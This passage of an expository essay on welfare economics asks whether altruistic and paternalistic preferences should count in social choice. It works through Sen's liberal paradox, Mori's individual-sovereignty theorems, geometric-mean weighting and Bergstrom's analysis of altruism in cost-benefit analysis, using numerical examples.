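| From Ann | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| From Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| From Cara | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| From Dan | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| From Eve | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Effective weight | 0.5 | 2.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 5 |

Every row adds up to 1, so the five rows add up to 5, and the column totals must also add up to 5. Ben can have 2.75 only because Ann, Dan and Eve have less than 1 each. But in the open-ended sum for the park, Ann's concern for Ben raised the total for three people to 4 without taking anything from her.

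If preferences count as each person's say, the fixed share prevents double counting, because nobody has more than one share. Eve's share counts in full even though she wants nothing for herself. But the rule is still open to Dworkin's complaint about popularity. Ben has nearly three times Cara's weight because his neighbours like him, so if they both want the same site, she is likely to lose.

The rule therefore gives everyone equal weight to assign, but Ben's interests still receive more weight than Cara's. Whether that is unfair depends on what Cara is entitled to. If she is entitled to as much say as anyone else, she has no complaint, just as she would have none about equal wages if Ann spent half of hers on presents for Ben. But if she is entitled to a decision that gives her interests as much weight as Ben's, an equal share at the start is not enough. The wage comparison is also imperfect,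 because Ann's presents don't reduce Cara's income, whereas the weight Ann gives Ben can prevent Cara from getting the library.

The rule measures welfare badly. A mother who cares about each of her three children as much as herself would keep a quarter of her weight, so the rule would count only a quarter of the pain of her toothache, even though it hurts her as much as it would hurt anyone. Equal shares also have no special authority when preferences are treated as evidence, because the weight of an opinion should depend on how accurate and independent it is.

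Under this rule, people whom nobody else cares about still keep their own weight. Cara has no admirers, but she holds a fifth of the total however popular Ben becomes. The rule also limits what a large group gains from favouring its own. Suppose there is a majority of 80 people and a minority of 20, and everyone cares only about members of their own group. With fixed shares, the majority has a total weight of 80 and the minority 20, however each group's members divide it among themselves. In an open-ended sum, if each person places a coefficient of 0.1 on every fellow member, someone in the majority has an effective weight of 1 + 79 × 0.1 = 8.9, and someone in the minority has 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. With fixed shares, a minority can still lose the support of sympathetic outsiders who decide to help someone else, but its members keep the weight they started with.

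People who give away a lot of their weight and receive little are at greatest risk. Eve has an effective weight of zero, so the town could build something that would make her ill without her illness counting at all. Sobel discusses a similar objection from Amartya Sen, which he calls powerful. Sen observed that an idealist's readiness to sacrifice himself for a cause does not entitle others to ignore his well-being. Sobel suggests that a person's basic needs should perhaps always count, and that the autonomy principle should govern the rest. If an idealist would rather save the rain forest than have great coffee, nobody wrongs her by giving the coffee no weight.

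A fixed-share rule could set such a floor by requiring everyone to keep, say, half their weight. Eve would then have 0.5 and Ben 2.25. The rule would still allow a more troubling pattern, in which every wife in a community gives half her weight to her husband and no husband gives any back, so that husbands have 1.5 each and wives have 0.5. The wives may have chosen this freely, or they may have grown up believing that their own interests matter less. Sobel thinks that self-denying preferences may not be fully autonomous when people hold them in a culture that treats them as second-class or as natural carers, so someone who accepts his principle can still object to the result. But an official who sees only how the wives divide their weight cannot tell which explanation is true.

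A mathematical model shows that generous people need not lose out. *Dworkin's Paradox* (Baek, Choi and Kim 2012) describes a society in which each person states how a fixed total of welfare should be divided. Each person's welfare depends on how closely the actual division matches the one they wanted, whereas the rule in the table pools the stated shares. The solution is a division consistent with the welfare levels it produces. If one person wants equal halves and the other wants 99 per cent for herself, the stable division gives the egalitarian about 72 per cent and the selfish person about 28. This happens because an equal division satisfies the egalitarian but frustrates the selfish person, which lowers her welfare and moves the division still further from what she wants.

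Desdemona would prefer this to a quarter of the cake. The methods differ in how they treat frustration. Gibbard's divider gives Iago more cake because he asks for more, whereas Baek and colleagues treat unmet demands as a loss of welfare that nobody makes up for. Their result depends on the strong assumption that welfare consists entirely in getting the distribution one prefers. They show what follows from that assumption without claiming to show how anyone ought to divide a cake.

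### Preferences that people actually have

Economists usually leave concern for others out of a social welfare function, a formula for ranking policies by how they affect the members of society. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, argues that they should include it. He thinks that in a democracy the formula should express the population's values, and many people care about more than their own consumption. He cites Fehr and Charness, who ask in a review of experiments why economists, who are committed to respecting people's preferences, would compute the best policies as if everybody were selfish.

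Manski quotes the economist Marc Fleurbaey's explanation of the usual practice, that resources should not depend on "the contingent distribution of benevolent and malevolent feelings". Manski takes this as a remark about simplifying the analysis, but the words he quotes give a moral reason, much like Dworkin's. Fleurbaey could accept all the evidence that people care about others and still think it unfair for Cara's library to depend on who likes whom.

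In Manski's model, each person's utility is the sum of a self-centred part, which depends on what that person chooses from the options available, and a distributional part, which depends on which options everyone has. A utilitarian planner maximizes the average of this sum across people. Manski applies the model to a beneficial option, such as a medical treatment, that the planner can offer to only some of the population. In this example, people like wide access but dislike unequal access.

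Suppose offering the treatment to everyone would raise average self-centred utility by 2, and people value wide access at a further 1. If the planner offers the treatment to a randomly chosen fraction *p* of the population, these gains come to 3*p*. Suppose also that the average person's dislike of inequality creates a loss of 10*p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when exactly half have access. If there is enough treatment for 80 per cent, the gains are 2.4 and the loss is 1.6, so the planner should offer it. If there is enough for only half, the gains are 1.5 and the loss is 2.5. The loss would still exceed the gains if fewer people were offered the treatment, so the planner should withhold it from everyone.

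Manski presents this as a consequence of taking people's preferences for equality seriously. It is troubling if the planner's aim is welfare, because some people go without a treatment that would have helped them and the others gain only the satisfaction of a wish about society. It is easier to defend as respect for what the population wants. In the model, a preference for equal access depends on which options people have and not on whether they want them, so it is not a deferring preference. Manski's argument therefore supports counting much more than Ann's concern for Ben.

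Planners would also have to find out what these preferences are, and ordinary behaviour may not reveal them. Manski proves that a rational person with strong distributional preferences will behave exactly like a selfish one under any given policy, provided that one person's choice has no effect on the overall distribution and the self-centred part of utility is separable from the rest. Someone who strongly wants a more equal society will still choose the best treatment on offer for themselves, but might choose a more equal policy if put in charge. Manski acknowledges that the result is hard to reconcile with some behaviour, such as small donations to large charities. He recommends surveys that ask people what they would choose in hypothetical situations.

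Such surveys would pick up prejudice as well as kindness. Manski accepts that some people want more of certain kinds of inequality, or want society to discriminate against certain groups, and that utilitarian planning can include these preferences too. He then concentrates on preferences for equity, but if a preference deserves weight because people have it, a planner has no reason to count the wish for equality and ignore the wish for discrimination.

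A variation on his treatment example shows the problem. Suppose there is enough treatment for only one of two equally large groups, and it would raise each member's self-centred utility by 5 in the first group or 4 in the second. Treating the first group raises average self-centred utility by 2.5, and treating the second raises it by 2. If prejudice against the first group adds another 1 to average utility when the second group gets the treatment, the totals are 2.5 and 3, and the planner gives the treatment to the group whose members benefit less from it.

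Harsanyi's ban on antisocial preferences would block this result, but a planner who adopts it no longer simply expresses what the population wants. A narrower policy would count only preferences for someone else to get what they want. This would include Ann's concern for Ben and exclude a wish to keep treatment from people who want it. It would still admit favouritism, because someone prejudiced against the first group can truthfully say that he wants the second group to have the treatment its members are asking for.

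## Theorems on individual sovereignty and unanimity

A planner who counts everything people want will sometimes override a choice that seems to be one person's own business. In Manski's treatment example, the planner withheld a useful treatment from everyone because people disliked unequal access. Each patient would have accepted the treatment, and treating one patient would not have affected anyone else's health. Many liberals think society should leave such choices to the person concerned. But a society that always leaves them to that person will sometimes have to reject an option that everyone prefers, which the Pareto principle forbids.

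### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that individual sovereignty and unanimity conflict. His example, which Econlib retells, involves one copy of D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and his second choice is to read it himself.

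| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose society lets each man decide whether he reads the book. Prude would rather not read it, so society should prefer nobody reading it to Prude reading it. Lewd would rather read it, so society should prefer Lewd reading it to nobody reading it. But both men would prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle society should too. These three preferences form a cycle, so whichever outcome society picks, it should prefer another.

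Sen's condition, which he called Liberalism, requires only that each person have at least one pair of options on which society follows that person's preference. Even so, no aggregation rule that works for every possible combination of preferences can satisfy both this condition and the Pareto principle.

Neither man in the example defers to the other. Prude wants to keep the book from Lewd although Lewd wants it, and Lewd wants Prude to read it although Prude would hate to. If each wanted the other to have his own way, both would want Lewd to have the book and there would be no conflict. Some economists have avoided the paradox by ruling out certain combinations of preferences, but Mori gives up the Pareto principle instead.

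### Society's utility under individual sovereignty

In Mori's model, each person has an individual outcome, such as what they consume or which school they attend. A social outcome is a list of everyone's individual outcomes. People and society rank lotteries over these lists by expected utility. People may care about each other in almost any way, including paternalistically, but their preferences must satisfy mutual independence, meaning that they do not care how their own outcomes are correlated with other people's.

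Suppose one coin toss gives Ann and Ben each a prize on heads and nothing on tails, while another gives Ann a prize on heads and Ben a prize on tails. Each has an even chance of a prize in either toss, so mutual independence requires Ann to be indifferent between them. If she hates to have something that Ben lacks, she will prefer the first toss and violate the condition. The condition therefore excludes people like Desdemona, who wanted her share of the cake to match Iago's. It still allows Ann to object to inequality between Ben and Cara.

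Peter Fishburn proved in 1965 that a person whose preferences satisfy mutual independence has a utility function that is the sum of two parts. One part, their self-regarding utility, depends only on their own outcome, and the other depends only on what happens to everyone else.

Individual sovereignty requires that when two lotteries differ only in what happens to one person, society ranks them as that person does. It covers attitudes to risk as well as final outcomes. For example, a car passenger and the government may both want the passenger to avoid serious injury, but the government violates sovereignty if it requires a seatbelt because it is more cautious than the passenger.

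Mori's first theorem assumes that everyone satisfies mutual independence. Society then respects individual sovereignty if and only if its utility is a weighted sum of people's self-regarding utilities, with a positive weight on each.

1. Take two lotteries that give Ben the same chances and give everyone else the same chances, but differ in how Ben's luck goes together with theirs. Ben is indifferent because of mutual independence, so by sovereignty society is indifferent too. Society's utility must therefore split into one part for Ben's outcome and another for everyone else's.
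2. The same holds for every other person. Now start from any social outcome and move to another by changing one person's outcome at a time. Each change adds or subtracts an amount that depends only on the person concerned, so society's utility is a sum with one term per person.
3. When only Ben's lottery changes, society has to rank the possibilities as he does, so its term for Ben must be his self-regarding utility times some positive number, plus a constant that makes no difference.

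In Sen's paradox, suppose both men give "nobody reads it" a value of 0. Prude would lose 1 by reading the book and 2 if Lewd read it, while Lewd would gain 1 by reading it and 2 if Prude did. Society counts only Prude's loss of 1 and Lewd's gain of 1, because the 2s concern what the other man reads. With any positive weights, it therefore ranks Lewd reading the book first, nobody reading it second and Prude reading it last. This removes the cycle, but society now prefers Lewd to read the book even though both men would rather Prude did.

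Although sovereignty concerns only choices that affect one person, the theorem removes meddling from every choice, including those that affect thousands. But the theorem does not remove double counting. If the town gives Ann and Cara a weight of 1 and Ben a weight of 2, its utility is still a positive weighted sum of self-regarding utilities, so it respects sovereignty and the park still wins by 20 to 15. Mori's first theorem therefore supports Dworkin's objection to counting busybodies' preferences, but not his objection to counting Ann's, since her concern for Ben can still enter through Ben's weight.

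The theorem also bears less on the park than it seems to, because the town has only one site. The second step of the proof changes one person's outcome at a time, but replacing the library with the park changes the outcomes of Ann, Ben and Cara together. None of the town's choices affects only one person, so sovereignty does not restrict the town. If there were a second site, the town could build the park or not without affecting the library, and sovereignty would let Ben decide.

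Mori makes the same point with three people and three houses. Nobody can move unless somebody else moves too, so sovereignty doesn't restrict how society ranks the possible allocations. We cannot tell from the people's rankings whether someone wants the first house for herself or wants to keep another person out of it. A single vacant house restores the theorem, because people can then move one at a time. The two men in Sen's example can also act one at a time. They are not fully independent, as *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out, because at most one of them can read the book. But either can put it down without forcing the other to pick it up.

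Most disputes over scarce resources are more like the park case than the book case. The theorem applies to them only if society also ranks outcomes it cannot bring about, such as Ben's park and Cara's library both occupying the same plot. People may find it hard to form preferences about such outcomes.

### Weights from people's concern for one another

The first theorem does not determine the weights. Mori's second theorem derives them from how people already compare each other's interests, for instance when they give to one charity rather than another. It assumes that everyone cares at least slightly about everyone else, and that this concern depends only on the other person's self-regarding utility. All concern is therefore non-paternalistic, even in its attitude to risk. Mori concedes that this assumption is strong.

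If Ann is indifferent between a certain improvement for Cara and an even chance of some improvement for Ben, she values Ben's improvement twice as much as Cara's. Society needs a way to combine her ratio of 2 with everyone else's. The theorem imposes three conditions on how it does so:

- Independence of outside concerns: when a decision affects only some people, society looks only at preferences about those people. If a student outside the group changes her mind about her own school, this should not change how society allocates places within the group.
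- Unanimity: if everyone has exactly the same preferences about everything, society has those preferences too. The Pareto principle is much stronger, because it applies whenever people agree about two options, however much they disagree about the rest.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which preferences.

With three or more people, only one rule satisfies all three conditions. Society's weight on person *j* is the geometric mean of the coefficients that people place on *j*'s self-regarding utility:

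*w*(*j*) = [*a*(1, *j*) × *a*(2, *j*) × … × *a*(*n*, *j*)]^(1/*n*).

An ordinary average of the ratios would lead to contradictions. Suppose three people value Ben's improvement at 4, 1 and 1/4 times Cara's. The average is 1.75, so society would value Ben's improvement more. But the same people value Cara's improvement at 1/4, 1 and 4 times Ben's, which also averages 1.75, so society would value Cara's more. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. The proof similarly requires that society's ratio between Ben and Cara, multiplied by its ratio between Cara and Dan, equal its ratio between Ben and Dan. Together with unanimity and anonymity, this requirement leaves only the geometric mean.

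The theorem does not allow the zeros in the earlier table for the town, because a single zero would make a person's weight zero. Suppose instead that each of the three townspeople cares about the others with a coefficient of 0.1, except that Ann still cares about Ben as much as about herself.

| | Ann's self-regarding utility | Ben's self-regarding utility | Cara's self-regarding utility |
|---|---|---|---|
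| Ann's coefficients | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ben's coefficients | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Cara's coefficients | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Geometric mean | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.22 |

Adding the coefficients gives Ben 1.75 times Cara's weight, and taking their geometric mean gives him about 2.15 times. The park wins under both rules. The geometric rule increases Ben's advantage here, although its weights come from conditions that look fair. Anonymity even requires society to give Ann's concern for Ben the same standing as Ben's concern for himself.

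Mori's worry about popularity and prejudice applies to this rule. Prejudice can have a large effect because the geometric mean is sensitive to very small numbers. Suppose three out of four people care equally about Ben and Cara, and the fourth gives Cara one ten-thousandth of the weight he gives Ben. The fourth root of 1/10,000 is 1/10, so society gives Cara a tenth of Ben's weight. If all four gave Ben a weight of 1, an ordinary average would give Cara about three quarters of Ben's weight. Someone who only pretends to be prejudiced, in order to help Ben, can have the same effect.

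The theorem might also describe, rather than recommend, how existing political systems compare people's interests. Mori thinks that on this reading the danger of prejudice justifies courts and constitutions, which respond less directly to what people want and can protect groups that the majority dislikes.

### A change that everyone wants

The geometric rule can also reject a unanimous preference. Mori proves this with a three-person case. Write *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ for the three self-regarding utilities, and suppose that people's full utilities are

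*u*₁ = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃,

*u*₂ = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃/8,

*u*₃ = *s*₁ + *s*₂/8 + *s*₃.

Everyone places a coefficient of 1 on the first person, whose weight is therefore 1. The coefficients on the second person are 1, 1 and 1/8, and that person's weight is the cube root of their product, which is 1/2. The third person's weight is also 1/2, so society's utility is *s*₁ + *s*₂/2 + *s*₃/2.

Now consider a change that costs the first person 8.9 and gives each of the others 8.

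| | Calculation | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| First person's full utility | −8.9 + 8 + 8 | +7.1 |
| Second person's full utility | −8.9 + 8 + 1 | +0.1 |
| Third person's full utility | −8.9 + 1 + 8 | +0.1 |
| Society's utility | −8.9 + 4 + 4 | −0.9 |

All three people want the change, including the one it leaves personally worse off, but it lowers society's utility. That utility in this case equals (4*u*₂ + 4*u*₃ − *u*₁)/7, so the rule in effect gives the first person's full utility a negative weight. The more that person wants the change for the others' sake, the lower its social utility.

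Sovereignty does not cause this. If society added the three full utilities, its weights on the self-regarding utilities would be 3, 2.125 and 2.125. Because these are all positive, society would respect sovereignty. It would also accept the change, for a total gain of 7.3. When all concern is non-paternalistic, a society can therefore satisfy both sovereignty and the Pareto principle.

A rule that adds full utilities has to drop independence of outside concerns. Society must first put the utilities on a common scale, for example by making each person's run from zero to one. If Ann comes to care strongly about Dan, everything else she wants takes up less of her scale. Her view about Ben and Cara then carries less weight, even in decisions that do not affect Dan. This is a defect, but overruling three people who agree seems worse, especially if society counts preferences to give people a say.

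Giving everyone's self-regarding utility equal weight can also conflict with unanimity. The council gave the mother's and son's interests equal weight when it paid for her evening classes, although both preferred his music lessons. By Harsanyi's theorem, a society that obeys the Pareto principle must add up their full utilities with some positive weights, say a for the mother and b for the son. Because she cares about him twice as much as about herself, her self-regarding utility then gets weight a and his gets 2a + b, which is more than twice as much. A strict version of Dworkin's equality therefore requires society to reject some unanimous preferences.

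The Pareto principle does not require the town to favour Ben over Cara, though. If the town gave Ann's and Ben's full utilities a weight of 0.5 each and Cara's a weight of 1, Ben's and Cara's interests would count equally, and the library would win by 13.5 to 10. Ann and Ben could complain that the town had halved their say because Ann cares about Ben. But the three disagree about the site, so the town would not have overruled a unanimous preference.

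### Following people's ethical views

The conflict is harder to avoid when concern is paternalistic. Eden and Piacquadio (2025), in *The Ethical Mirror*, keep the Pareto principle and show that society's ranking must then closely follow people's ethical views. If people dislike income inequality among strangers, for instance, this tightly limits how much or how little inequality society may tolerate. Society must also be paternalistic if people are paternalistic about each other's choices.

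Eden and Piacquadio's model is close to Mori's. In both, each person's utility is the sum of a self-regarding part and a part that can express paternalistic concern for others. Mori requires society to follow a person's preferences when only that person's outcome changes, and as a result society largely ignores what people want for others. Eden and Piacquadio instead require society's welfare to rise with each individual's utility, and Mori observes that society then largely ignores what people want for themselves.

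A made-up example shows why one of the two requirements must be given up. Suppose 101 people cycle to work. Each would gain 10 by riding without a helmet, but also wants each of the others to wear one, with strength 0.2. If everyone rides without a helmet, each person gains 10 and loses 100 × 0.2 = 20. All 101 people therefore prefer that everyone wear a helmet, and by the Pareto principle society should prefer it too.

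Now suppose everyone is wearing a helmet and one cyclist takes hers off. Only her outcome changes and she prefers it, so by sovereignty society should approve. The same applies to each remaining cyclist in turn, so by sovereignty society should prefer that none of the 101 wear a helmet.

The result depends on each person's total concern for the others. Among 31 cyclists, each person would lose only 30 × 0.2 = 6 from the others' bare heads, and nobody would want a general helmet rule. If people's concern for each stranger stays the same as the population grows, their wishes about others will eventually outweigh their wishes for themselves.

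Whether society should require helmets depends partly on what the 0.2 represents. If it is real worry, a helmet rule makes everyone happier, and a planner who measures welfare has a good reason to adopt it. If it is only an opinion about how others should behave, the rule reduces everyone's enjoyment by 10 and improves nobody's life by their own account, unless having one's opinions satisfied is itself a benefit. If the aim is to give people a say, the rule has support, since all the cyclists would vote for it, although each would also like to be exempt. Their agreement is weak evidence that helmets are wise, because each cyclist would impose a helmet on others but refuse one for herself.

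Unanimity can also mislead when people want the same thing for incompatible reasons, which economists call spurious unanimity. Prude wants to read the book to keep it from Lewd, because he thinks it corrupts people. Lewd wants Prude to read it, presumably because he thinks it would do Prude good. If either man is right about the book, the other has no reason for his preference. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that Prude should read it, though someone who treats preferences as each person's say in the decision may still want to respect that agreement.

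Giving any independent value to private choice leads to the same difficulty. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) cites a 2001 proof by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell that a continuous social ranking cannot satisfy the Pareto principle if it depends on anything besides people's utilities. Suppose two policies give everyone the same utility, but the social ranking places the first higher because that policy leaves people freer. If the second policy then becomes very slightly better for everyone, a continuous ranking will still place the first higher, even though everyone prefers the second. Someone who values freedom for its own sake can accept this, but must then be willing to override everyone's preferences to preserve their freedom.

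### Whose business a choice is

The conflict also depends on what it means for a choice to affect only one person. In Mori's model, a choice affects only Lewd if nothing different happens to anyone else, however much Prude minds. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) instead requires that everyone else's utility stay the same. A Liberalism condition based on this test is compatible with a weak form of the Pareto principle, and together they imply that society's utility is a weighted sum of people's full utilities.

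This avoids the paradox by making the private sphere smaller. Prude minds when Lewd reads the book, so Lewd's reading no longer counts as his own business. In the cycling case, no one would have the right to ride without a helmet, because 100 other people would object. Affection has the same effect as disapproval. If Ann cares whether Ben gets his park, the park counts as affecting Ann, even when it costs nobody anything. The more people care about one another, the less each can decide alone. Under the second test, people who value sovereignty as protection against nosy neighbours would lose it in exactly the cases where they need it.

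Even under Mori's test, people may disagree about whether a choice affects anyone else. Suppose Ben and Cara each run a stall at a fair, and whether a stall is profitable under each of two possible layouts depends on the weather.

| Weather | Ben's estimate | Cara's estimate | Who profits under layout A | Who profits under layout B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50% | 25% | Both | Neither |
| Mixed | 25% | 25% | Ben | Cara |
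| Wet | 25% | 50% | Neither | Both |

Ben thinks that his chance of a profit is 75 per cent under layout A and 25 per cent under layout B, while Cara's is 50 per cent under either. He therefore believes that the choice affects only his stall, and he wants A. Cara thinks that her chance is 25 per cent under A and 75 per cent under B, while Ben's is 50 per cent under either. She therefore believes that the choice affects only her stall, and she wants B. Society cannot defer to both, so Mori, who supplies these numbers, limits sovereignty to lotteries whose probabilities everyone agrees on. With that limit and a mild assumption of self-interest, society's utility is again a positive weighted sum of self-regarding utilities.

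### Correcting and reporting preferences

Segal and Zhou (2026), in *Aggregating Wrong Preferences*, consider people who regard some of their neighbours' preferences as wrong, perhaps as harmful or immoral. Such people may refuse to give those preferences any weight themselves, yet agree that society should give them some, as a compromise with others who think society should accept them.

In Segal and Zhou's model, each person has a view about how to correct everybody's preferences, and society can combine these views in two ways. Each member can first combine everyone's preferences, as corrected by that member, and society can then combine the results. Or society can first combine everyone's views about Lewd's preferences, do the same for Prude's and everyone else's, and then combine the corrected preferences. Segal and Zhou show that if both methods produce the same ranking, society must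 add up functions of the corrected utilities. The reason is easiest to see in a table of numbers, where adding the rows first or the columns first gives the same total.

In the simplest case, society adds the corrected numbers themselves. Suppose reading the book is worth 6 to Lewd. Ann dislikes the book but thinks Lewd's wish should count in full, so she also enters 6, and Prude enters 0. The total is 12, and Lewd may read. If Prude instead thinks the book would ruin Lewd and enters −15, the total is −3, and society takes the book away. Tolerant neighbours can protect Lewd under this rule, but sovereignty would protect him even without them.

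All of these results assume that people's preferences are known. Sovereignty has an advantage when society has to ask people for their preferences, as it usually does. In a setting similar to Mori's, Michel Le Breton and Arunava Sen showed in 1999 that a rule gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences if and only if each person dictates their own outcome. If Ann's concern for Ben can affect what Cara gets, Ann may gain by exaggerating that concern.

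Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, find that this problem gets worse among people who try to help each other. In their model, the other players jointly do whatever is best for each person, given that person's own action. Such players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, unlike selfish players. But suppose a planner who does not know their preferences wants a procedure that leads to the right outcomes whatever strict preferences they have. If those outcomes must also satisfy a weak form of the Pareto principle, the only procedures that work are dictatorships, which always pick one particular person's favourite.

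With three or more selfish players, the planner has other options, such as letting one person appoint another to decide. Savva and colleagues show that even this fails when the players are altruists in the sense they define. Altruism in that sense concerns how people act, not what they want. Ann's concern for Ben, by contrast, is part of what she wants, and she may pursue it as strategically as Cara pursues the library.

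## Altruism in cost-benefit analysis

So far the park and the library have cost nothing. When people have to pay for a project, concern for others affects the calculation differently. Governments often use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a project's costs and benefits, both measured in money. The benefit to each person is measured by their willingness to pay, the most they would give up in return for the project. If you would pay at most £30 for a safer road, then getting the road and paying £30 leaves you as well off as before.

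Economists can sometimes infer willingness to pay from what people buy, or from the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs. But Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, points out that a person may be willing to give something up to protect a wilderness area they will never visit, and markets do not generally reveal this. Economists therefore use surveys to ask people what they would be willing to pay, a method called contingent valuation.

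Survey answers about willingness to pay can include what people would pay for the sake of others. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, describes a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina. On average, people would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as for themselves alone, and about six times as much for everyone in the country. If analysts count these larger sums, many more safety projects will pass a cost-benefit test.

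### Counting what others pay

In *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?*, Milgrom (1993) criticized contingent valuation and argued that analysts should add up only private values, meaning what people would pay for their own benefit. Bergstrom had reached the same conclusion in an earlier paper, for people whose concern for one another is non-paternalistic.

He illustrates it with two people who live together but keep separate budgets. A larger flat would give each of them an extra room worth $100 a month. Each would also pay $50 a month for the other to have an extra room. The private values come to $200, and concern for each other raises the total to $300. The larger flat costs an extra $250 a month, so it seems they should move. But if they split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100. Each loses $25 and is also sorry that the other has lost $25.

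In that story the two people split the cost equally. To see whether another division could help, suppose a road barrier costs £100 and is worth £60 to Fay and £30 to Gus. Fay values any net gain to Gus half as much as an equal gain to herself, while Gus cares only about himself. An analyst who adds Fay's concern to the benefits counts another £15, half of Gus's £30, which brings the total to £105, and so recommends the barrier.

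| Fay pays | Gus pays | Fay's own net gain | Gus's net gain | Fay's gain, including her concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £50 | +£10 | −£20 | £0 |
| £60 | £40 | £0 | −£10 | −£5 |
| £70 | £30 | −£10 | £0 | −£10 |
| £80 | £20 | −£20 | +£10 | −£15 |

Fay gains only if she pays less than £50, and Gus gains only if she pays more than £70, so no division of the cost leaves both better off. The analyst counted Fay's pleasure at Gus's benefit but forgot that she also minds what he pays. If he pays £30, she values his benefit at £15 and his payment at −£15. These cancel, so the barrier is worth £90 in total.

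The same thing happens in larger groups. If the government charges everyone exactly what a project is worth to them, nobody has a net gain or loss, so people who care about each other's net gains have no reason to pay extra. If the private values add up to more than the cost, the government can charge everyone a little less and leave them all better off. Johansson and Kriström (2021) show in *On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments* that concern for others also drops out when the government taxes income at a flat or rising rate.

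Unlike Dworkin's argument, this one has no premise about equality, and it is compatible with the view that Gus's interests should have extra weight. Suppose society adds up full utilities, so that Gus's net gain has a weight of 1.5. If Fay pays the whole £100, she loses £40 and Gus gains £30. The weighted total is 1.5 × 30 − 40 = +5, so society would approve the barrier. But if Fay gave Gus £30 instead, he would gain as much and she would lose £10 less. Gus's extra weight is therefore a reason to give him money rather than to build the barrier.

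Money could settle the park dispute in a similar way. If the numbers in that example are thousands of pounds, the town could build the library and Cara could pay Ben 11, which is more than the 10 he would gain from the park. Cara would keep 1 instead of nothing. Ann would get her 3 and would also be happier about Ben's 11 than about the 10. All three would prefer this to the park, so Ann's concern for Ben would no longer support building the park.

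But if Cara pays nothing, Ben loses his park and Ann has good reason to object. Cost-benefit analysis tests only whether the people who gain could compensate those who lose, and governments often leave the compensation unpaid. Bergstrom therefore treats passing this test as a first step, after which the government still has to find out who will actually pay and who will lose.

### When the private test is too strict

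Bergstrom proves that if concern is non-paternalistic and nobody wishes anyone else ill, any project that passes the private test could benefit everyone. Some projects that fail the test could benefit everyone too.

One reason is that people may want to give money away. Suppose Fay cares twice as much about Gus's net gain as about her own. If Fay pays £90 for the barrier and Gus pays £10, her own net loss is £30 and his net gain is £20. She values his gain at £40, so both are better off. But both would be even better off if she gave him £25 in cash and nobody built the barrier. Bergstrom notes that when people want to make such transfers, even a completely wasteful project can appear to benefit everyone. He therefore also considers starting points from which no transfer of money alone would benefit everyone.

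Even from such a starting point, the private test can reject a good project if it makes money more useful to someone. Suppose Gus has £30, and a power line would triple the value of each pound to him. He would pay at most £20 for it, because £10 with the line is as good as £30 without it. The line costs £25 and is of no use to Fay, so it fails the private test. Fay again values Gus's gains at half her own, so she wouldn't give him cash before he has power. But if she pays £20 towards the line and he pays £5, his remaining £25 is as good as £75 was before. He gains the equivalent of £45, which is worth £22.50 to her, more than the £20 she paid.

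A stronger result holds for goods that a government can increase or reduce by small amounts, such as clean air. If people's private values for a little more of the good add up to less than its cost, no increase of any size can benefit everyone. Bergstrom's proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Since the last unit costs more than it is worth, the government could provide slightly less of the good and share out the savings so that everyone is better off.
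2. Suppose that some increase could also make everyone better off.
3. The government could then blend the reduction and the increase so as to return to the original amount of the good, but with money divided differently. If people like a mixture at least as much as the worse of its two ingredients, and each extra unit costs at least as much as the last, everyone will prefer this blend to the starting point.
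4. A transfer of money alone would then benefit everyone, but the theorem assumes that no such transfer exists.

Critics have doubted how far this applies to real projects. Messer, Platt and colleagues (2006), in *Ecosystem Values and Surface Water Protection*, cite the economist Nicholas Flores, who argued in 2002 that results about small changes from an ideal starting point cannot be used to judge whether a specific project could benefit everyone. Governments usually choose between whole projects, start from inefficient levels of provision, and pay through taxes that leave some people better off and others worse off. The power line example supports Flores, but it doesn't support a general rule of adding concern for others to the benefits, because Fay's barrier would also pass under that rule.

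The environmental economist Michael Hanemann objected to Milgrom on different grounds, arguing that a value based on altruism is as legitimate as one based on any other motive. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that Fay's concern for Gus doesn't matter, but the argument against adding £15 doesn't depend on that view. It treats her concern for what Gus pays as just as legitimate as her concern for what he gets. Hanemann's point is stronger when nothing on the cost side cancels the benefit. For example, someone who would pay to save whooping cranes cares about creatures that bear none of the cost and whose own benefit isn't already counted in the sum.

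### Concern for safety

Concern for one part of another person's life can have the same effect. Suppose Fay cares about Gus's safety but not about his money, so she still values his £30 safety gain at £15 but doesn't mind what he pays. If she pays £72 and he pays £28, she gains £60 from her own safety and £15 from his, which leaves her £3 ahead. He gains £30 from his safety, which leaves him £2 ahead. Both are better off, so the correct total is £105.

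Concern for other people's safety but not their overall welfare is paternalistic. The economist Michael Jones-Lee called it safety-focused altruism and showed that analysts should count it in full. They should ignore concern for others' safety that comes from caring about their overall welfare, and count it in part if people care about both but give extra weight to safety.

Suppose Fay values Gus's safety gain half as much as he does and counts each pound he pays as a 25p loss to herself. If he pays his full £30, her concern adds £15 for his safety and subtracts £7.50 for his payment. The barrier is then worth £97.50, so a project costing £95 could benefit both, but one costing £100 could not.

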